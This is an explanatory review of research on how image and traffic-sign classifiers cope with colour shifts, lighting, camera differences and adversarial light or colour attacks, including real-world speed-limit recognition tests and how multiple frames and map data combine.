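Hosseini and Poovendran applied their colour search to a network trained against worst-case pixel noise. The search cut the network's accuracy from 87.3 to 8.4 per cent, almost as low as that of the ordinary VGG16. Bhattad and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet-152 on cAdv pictures made for the smaller ResNet-50. The ordinary version mislabelled 7 to 17 per cent of the pictures, and the adversarially trained version mislabelled 10 to 19 per cent.

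Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, found that adversarial training can make a network rely more on colour. They replaced every pixel in a picture with the picture's average colour, which removes all shape and texture. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified 8.0 per cent of these pictures correctly, and adversarially trained versions 15.6 to 17.6 per cent. ImageNet networks showed the same tendency, but all scored below half a per cent.

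The researchers then added a plain red, green, blue or white border to each picture. A border 5 pixels wide covers less than 9 per cent of an ImageNet picture and hides little of the object, but it reduced accuracy more than twice as much in adversarially trained networks as in ordinary ones. Their accuracy also varied more with the border's colour. The researchers suggest that adversarial training makes many of a network's internal responses nearly identical, which leaves it with less capacity for complex patterns, so it relies on simple features such as colour.

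A border also adds strong edges at the sides of the picture, so colour may not be the only cause of the loss. Carletti and colleagues did not test a mild tint over the whole picture. Their results make it plausible that training against pixel noise increases sensitivity to tints, but do not establish it.

Training on the kind of change used in the test works much better. Hosseini and Poovendran trained VGG16 on randomly colour-shifted pictures, which raised its accuracy under their search from 5.7 to 69.1 per cent but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 93.6 to 89.9 per cent. Hsiao and colleagues trained sign classifiers on pictures from their light search, which reduced the search's daytime success rate from 61–82 per cent to 12–21 per cent. In both studies, the same simulator produced the training and test changes, so the benefit may be smaller in real light.

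### Training sign classifiers with descriptions

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, August 2026) describes LAMDA, a method that aims to make sign classifiers more robust without using attack pictures in training. A vision-language model first describes the signs in the training pictures, for example "Red sign with white bar; no entry." A second model converts these descriptions and the names of the sign types into lists of numbers.

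The classifier then trains on ordinary pictures with two extra penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{descriptions}}+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{names}}$$

The description penalty pushes the features of each picture towards the description of the correct sign. The name penalty teaches the classifier which sign types have similar names. Setting both $\lambda$ and $\mu$ to 1 gave the best results. After training, the researchers discard the language components, so the finished classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one.

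They tested four networks on shadows, printed patches and light patches made with Hsiao and colleagues' method. The table shows accuracy under the light patches before LAMDA (in per cent) and the gains from LAMDA (in percentage points). Swin-T and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers.

| Network | GTSRB, gain on unaltered pictures | GTSRB under light, before | Gain | LISA, gain on unaltered pictures | LISA under light, before | Gain |
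|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.0 | 75.8 | 3.6 | −0.2 | 48.4 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 3.9 | 73.8 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 42.3 | 13.2 |
| Swin-T | 0.5 | 75.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 11.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.0 | 71.1 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 43.3 | 1.5 |

The largest gain was 13.2 points, against a median of about 3, but the network that achieved it still mislabelled 45 per cent of the LISA pictures with light patches. The two ResNets on GTSRB improved slightly more on unaltered pictures than under light, so their gains under light may simply reflect better classification overall. This cannot explain the two large gains on LISA. Judging by the number of networks, the study trained only one for each combination of settings, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

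LAMDA was the only one of ten methods to improve accuracy for every network, dataset and type of attack, but it was not always the best. On GTSRB, adjusting the contrast of each picture improved ViT-B/16's accuracy under light by 5.2 points, compared with 4.3 for LAMDA. The comparison covered only methods that train on clean pictures. It therefore left out adversarial training, the most effective defence in Hsiao and colleagues' tests, and does not show whether LAMDA can match it.

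MohajerAnsari and colleagues also made the attack pictures using two other classifiers and reused the same pictures for every network. A search aimed directly at a LAMDA-trained classifier would probably find more errors. They tested printed patches, but not light, on a real sign, and never tested a tint over the whole picture.

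## Repeated photographs and cars on the road

Most of the tests so far altered finished pictures in software. Two photographs of the same object taken with the same camera also differ slightly, because sensor noise, exposure and processing vary from shot to shot. Repeated photographs therefore show how often a classifier's labels change when nobody is trying to change them, although colour is only one of the things that vary.

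### Five phones in front of a screen

*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) compared a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and three phones from LG, HTC and Motorola. The researchers mounted the phones in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. Each phone photographed on-screen pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks from five angles. The researchers ran one pretrained classifier, MobileNetV2, on all the photographs and checked its labels by hand, accepting overlapping names such as "red wine" for a wine bottle.

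Accuracy was similar on every phone, at 59 to 64 per cent, but 14 to 17 per cent of the displayed pictures were labelled correctly on at least one phone and clearly wrongly on at least one other. This share, called instability, excludes pictures that were wrong on every phone, even if the wrong labels differed, so the share of pictures with a label change could be higher. Instability was much lower between angles on the same phone than between phones.

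A classifier's label can change even if the phone and the angle stay the same. A Galaxy S10 that nobody touched took two photographs of a water bottle one second apart. The classifier labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle", although few pixels differed by more than 5 per cent. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it does not show how common such changes are.

### Compression and image processing

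To look for causes, Cidon and colleagues varied one step at a time. For the first three rows of the table, they started from unprocessed (raw) photographs taken with the Samsung and the iPhone. For the last row, they ran the classifier on five phones with the same picture files.

| What varied | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (three levels) | 54.0% to 54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 53.9% to 55.2% | 9.66% |
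| Processing program (Photoshop or ImageMagick) | 49.96% and 54.75% | 14.11% |
| Phone processor and operating system | Not given | 0.64% |

The small effect in the last row probably came from differences in how the phones decode JPEG files, because it disappeared with PNG files.

A phone's image processor turns sensor readings into a picture by correcting colour, reducing noise and making other adjustments. Phone makers do not give full access to these steps, so the team used two computer programs, ImageMagick and Photoshop, as stand-ins. Switching programs produced almost as much instability as switching between five phones. If both accuracy figures cover the same photographs, about 9.5 per cent of them were classified correctly only with ImageMagick and 4.7 per cent only with Photoshop.

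This part of the study is closest to a natural colour change, since two processing programs usually render colour and brightness differently. They also differ in noise reduction and in how they reconstruct full colour from the sensor's readings, so the 14.11 per cent does not measure the effect of colour alone.

### Confidence and fine-tuning

When the classifier labelled the photographs from all the phones correctly, or all of them wrongly, its confidence helped distinguish the two cases. For unstable pictures, correct and wrong labels had almost identical confidence, and it was usually low. This fits the earlier account of margins. A noticeable minority of unstable pictures had very high confidence on one phone and low confidence on another, so a high score for a single photograph does not guarantee a stable label.

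The team then fine-tuned the classifier, meaning that they continued its training on their own photographs. They added a penalty for treating two versions of a picture differently:

$$L = L_0(x) + \alpha\,\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert_2$$

Here $L_0$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, *x* is a Samsung photograph, *x′* is another version of it, *f* gives the network's features just before the final layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new penalty. When *x′* was an iPhone photograph of the same displayed picture, instability between the two phones was 3.91 per cent, and with only ten iPhone photographs per class it was 4.22 per cent.

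Cidon and colleagues' best result was an instability of 3.91 per cent, 46 per cent lower than the 7.22 per cent from ordinary fine-tuning without the penalty. They describe the result as a reduction of about 75 per cent, apparently by comparing it with the original 14 to 17 per cent. But the original figure covers five phones and the later one only two, and more phones give more chances for disagreement.

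Random changes to hue, contrast, brightness, saturation and JPEG quality also reduced instability, without any photographs from the second phone. When these changes were combined with a related penalty that compares label probabilities instead of features, instability was 4.52 per cent, compared with 6.62 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning in the same set-up. Processing raw files identically for both phones reduced instability by only 11.5 per cent on average.

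All of these photographs are of a flat screen, and none of the five classes is a road sign. The study shows that ordinary differences between cameras can change the label an off-the-shelf classifier assigns, but its rates of label change may not apply to photographs taken on streets.

### Real cameras under controlled light

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a dataset that covers far more kinds of object. The team displayed 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them with the ceiling lamps on or off. They used automatic exposure and fixed combinations of shutter speed, aperture and ISO (the sensor's sensitivity setting).

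A screen emits light, whereas most road signs reflect it. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore built ImageNet-ES Diverse from photographs of objects that do not emit light, taken under six lighting arrangements (*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*). *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), a later study that uses both collections, explains that these objects were printed pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four pretrained networks. Under "Best", a photograph counts as correct if any of the 27 fixed settings gives the right label.

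| Network | Original pictures | Screen, automatic | Screen, average of 27 | Screen, best | Prints, automatic | Prints, average of 27 | Prints, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 92.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 | 63.1 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 95.3 | 30.8 | 18.5 | 74.6 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 98.5 | 45.5 | 29.3 | 87.9 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 98.0 | 62.8 | 35.3 | 92.8 |

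ResNet-50 labelled 92.4 per cent of the screen pictures correctly at one or more settings, but its average accuracy over all the settings was 50.4 per cent. The share of pictures it labelled correctly at every setting cannot be higher than that average, so it must have labelled at least 42 per cent of them correctly at some settings and wrongly at others. The same calculation gives a minimum of 18 per cent for DINOv2-g on the screen pictures and 57 per cent on the prints.

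Those rates are much higher than in the phone study, but the changes were also much larger. The brightest combination of settings is about 17 stops brighter than the darkest, and some of the photographs are unrecognisable. Both collections test exposure, noise and blur over a wide range. Neither varies the colour of the light as a separate setting or isolates small natural colour changes.

The automatic exposure results are more relevant to cars because the camera set its own exposure. ResNet-50 did worse on the screen pictures with automatic exposure than with an average fixed setting, probably because the camera set its exposure for the dark room and washed out the bright screen. In an example from the 2025 study, fast shutter speeds, which let in less light, improved photographs of the screen but not of the print. A brightly lit sign on a dark road could cause the same problem, but neither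 study tested one.

Turning the ceiling lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points under automatic exposure, and by up to 18.2 points under individual fixed settings.

### Training and choosing photographs for the classifier

Training on software distortions did not reliably prepare a network for real photographs. In the 2024 study, adding AugMix and a second distortion method, DeepAugment, to simpler colour changes raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7 to 57.4 per cent but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 50.4 to 49.1 per cent. In training without colour distortions, replacing half of the pictures with real photographs from the dark room raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6 to 55.8 per cent.

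However, the evidence on distortions is mixed. A ready-made ResNet-50 trained with the same two methods scored 53.3 per cent under automatic exposure, compared with 32.2 for the ordinary version. The higher-scoring model had also trained on a larger collection, which may explain part of the gain.

Baek and colleagues' 2025 method, Lens, leaves the network unchanged. It photographs the scene at several camera settings, runs the classifier on each picture and keeps the one for which the classifier's confidence is highest. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 32.1 to 78.6 per cent on the screen and from 17.6 to 43.3 per cent on the prints. Confidence was more useful here than for the unstable pictures in the phone study, perhaps because the photographs differed so much in quality. Baek and colleagues warn that the method could fail with a network that is often confidently wrong.

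Taking all 27 photographs requires 2.41 seconds, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 32 metres. Using only fast shutter speeds cuts the time to 0.16 seconds and the distance to about 2 metres. With another network, EfficientNet-B0, the faster version was about as accurate as the full one on the screen but less accurate on the prints, at 31.4 per cent compared with 39.6 per cent.

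### Neighbouring video frames

A car's camera normally records video, so the closest repeated photographs are neighbouring frames. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) grouped 57,897 frames from two video collections into 3,139 sets of pictures that human reviewers judged similar. For classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, the median drop in accuracy was 16 percentage points on one collection and 10 on the other.

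The study also tested three detectors. Changes between frames caused errors in both locating and naming objects, and a standard measure of detection quality fell by a median of 14 points. These networks date from 2019 or earlier. The result supports the concern that labels vary between similar frames, but it does not show how much of the variation comes from light, because in ordinary video an object's position, angle and sharpness change along with its colour.

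### Speed-limit displays over 4,500 miles

Since 2024, the European Union has required new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which uses a camera, map data or both to show the current speed limit and warn the driver when it changes. In 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, tested the system in three cars over more than three weeks and a little over 4,500 miles. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports two scores for each car.

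| Car | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The official European test requires the display to be correct for at least 90 per cent of the route's distance and to show a new limit within two seconds of the car passing the sign. Thatcham also checked the display each time the limit changed. If a car drives 100 miles with 20 changes of limit, and the display is wrong for half a mile after five of them, the display scores 97.5 per cent by distance but only 75 per cent by change. A long stretch of motorway with one limit can therefore offset many errors in towns when the score is based on distance.

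Neither score reflects how large the errors were. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually wrong by 10 miles per hour, while the BMW's errors were much larger. The BMW made the fewest errors, but some of them might matter more if the car used the displayed limit to control its speed.

### Why these errors cannot be assigned to colour

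The test measured what the driver saw on the display, which may differ from the label the camera system gave the sign. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating organisation, says the MG ZS Hybrid combines map-based limits with live camera readings. A wrong display could come from a misread or missed sign, an outdated map, or the rule that chooses between camera and map. Auto Express does not break down the results by weather or light.

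The causes Thatcham identified suggest something other than a simple tint. Al-Ani said the Tesla did worse in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and had trouble with LED signs. An LED sign may flicker or appear too bright to a camera, but neither problem is a colour shift in daylight. The testers also saw displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 miles per hour, which are not legal limits on British public roads. Some of the low numbers might be correct readings of signs on private land, such as car parks, but a camera could also have misread an ordinary sign.

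Carmakers' warnings mention light and colour. According to Jalopnik's *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*, Mazda warns that the camera can be disrupted by glare from the sun or oncoming headlights, and by entering or leaving a tunnel. Faded, discoloured or dirty signs may also go undetected. Mazda also lists bent signs, signs mounted too high or too low, a foggy windscreen and heavy luggage that tilts the front of the car upwards.

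Such warnings show that the makers consider difficult light a plausible cause of failure. They give no failure rates, and a maker has reason to list every condition that might cause trouble, so they cannot show how much colour matters compared with the sign's position.

A tester could separate the causes of a wrong speed limit by recording the camera's label, the map's limit and the displayed limit at every sign, then repeating the route in different light. Euro NCAP is introducing road tests of about 1,200 miles in at least three countries, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Sensors will monitor how each car responds to various signs and conditions. Unless these tests also record the camera's labels, it will be hard to tell whether colour caused an error.

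### A million sign pictures and a short drive

The TS-1M benchmark tests the classifier without a map. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, combined existing datasets and other online sources into about 1.27 million cropped pictures of 454 sign types from around the world. After training on this collection, ResNet-50 labelled 92.6 per cent of the test pictures correctly and CLIP 95.3 per cent. On signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, the figures were 87.7 and 93.1 per cent. Zhao and colleagues call these pictures "low-clarity", but they chose them by size, so the results don't measure the effect of colour specifically.

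Without further training, and given only the names of the sign types, CLIP classified 6.6 per cent of the pictures correctly. Adding descriptions of typical scenes and traffic rules raised this only to 9.7 per cent. Testing a model this inaccurate with tints would mostly record changes from one wrong label to another. This is an early version of CLIP, and newer models might do better.

About 293,000 of the pictures are altered copies, and 40 per cent of those have changed brightness, contrast or saturation. The researchers kept each original and its copies together when they split the collection into training and test sets. The test set should therefore contain many pairs that differ only in colour, so one could count how often a classifier's label changes within a pair. The benchmark reports accuracy for the whole test set and does not give separate results for these pairs.

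In the field experiment, the team drove a test vehicle along 1.4 kilometres of university roads. A CLIP model trained on TS-1M labelled the signs, and laser measurements helped place 34 of them on a three-dimensional map. The experiment shows that the components work together, but it does not show how reliable the labels were, because it provides no error rate for the drive and no comparison between lighting conditions.

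### How several frames and maps hide or correct a wrong label

At 30 miles per hour, a car whose camera records 30 frames per second and can read a sign from 50 metres away takes about 110 pictures of it. A system can combine the labels from several frames by majority vote. If each frame had an independent 10 per cent chance of a wrong label, a vote over five frames would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But if glare covers the sign in all five frames, the labels will tend to be wrong together and voting will help little.

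Map data provides a second source of evidence. If errors in different frames are independent, an ideal system multiplies the map's odds by the odds from each frame, as in the earlier example of shape and colour. In an invented example, the map gives odds of 50 to 1 that the limit is 30 rather than 50, and each frame labelled "50" gives odds of 20 to 1 that it is 50. After one frame, the combined odds still favour 30 by 50 to 20, so the display stays at 30 and the driver does not see the wrong label. After two, the odds favour 50 by 8 to 1, and the display changes. If the same glare affected both frames, the second adds almost no evidence, and a system that treats it as independent will change the display too soon.

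Carmakers use these sources differently. Jalopnik reports that GM's Traffic Sign Recognition takes speed limits from the navigation system, while Maserati and some Nissan models use both the camera and navigation data. A tint could not affect a display that relies only on map data.

Maps can also make the display wrong when the classifier's label is correct. Suppose roadworks lower a limit from 50 to 30 and the map still lists 50. The classifier may read the temporary sign correctly in the first frame, but the system will keep showing 50 until it has enough evidence to overrule the map. The display can therefore be wrong more or less often than the classifier, so Thatcham's scores cannot be converted into a rate of label changes.
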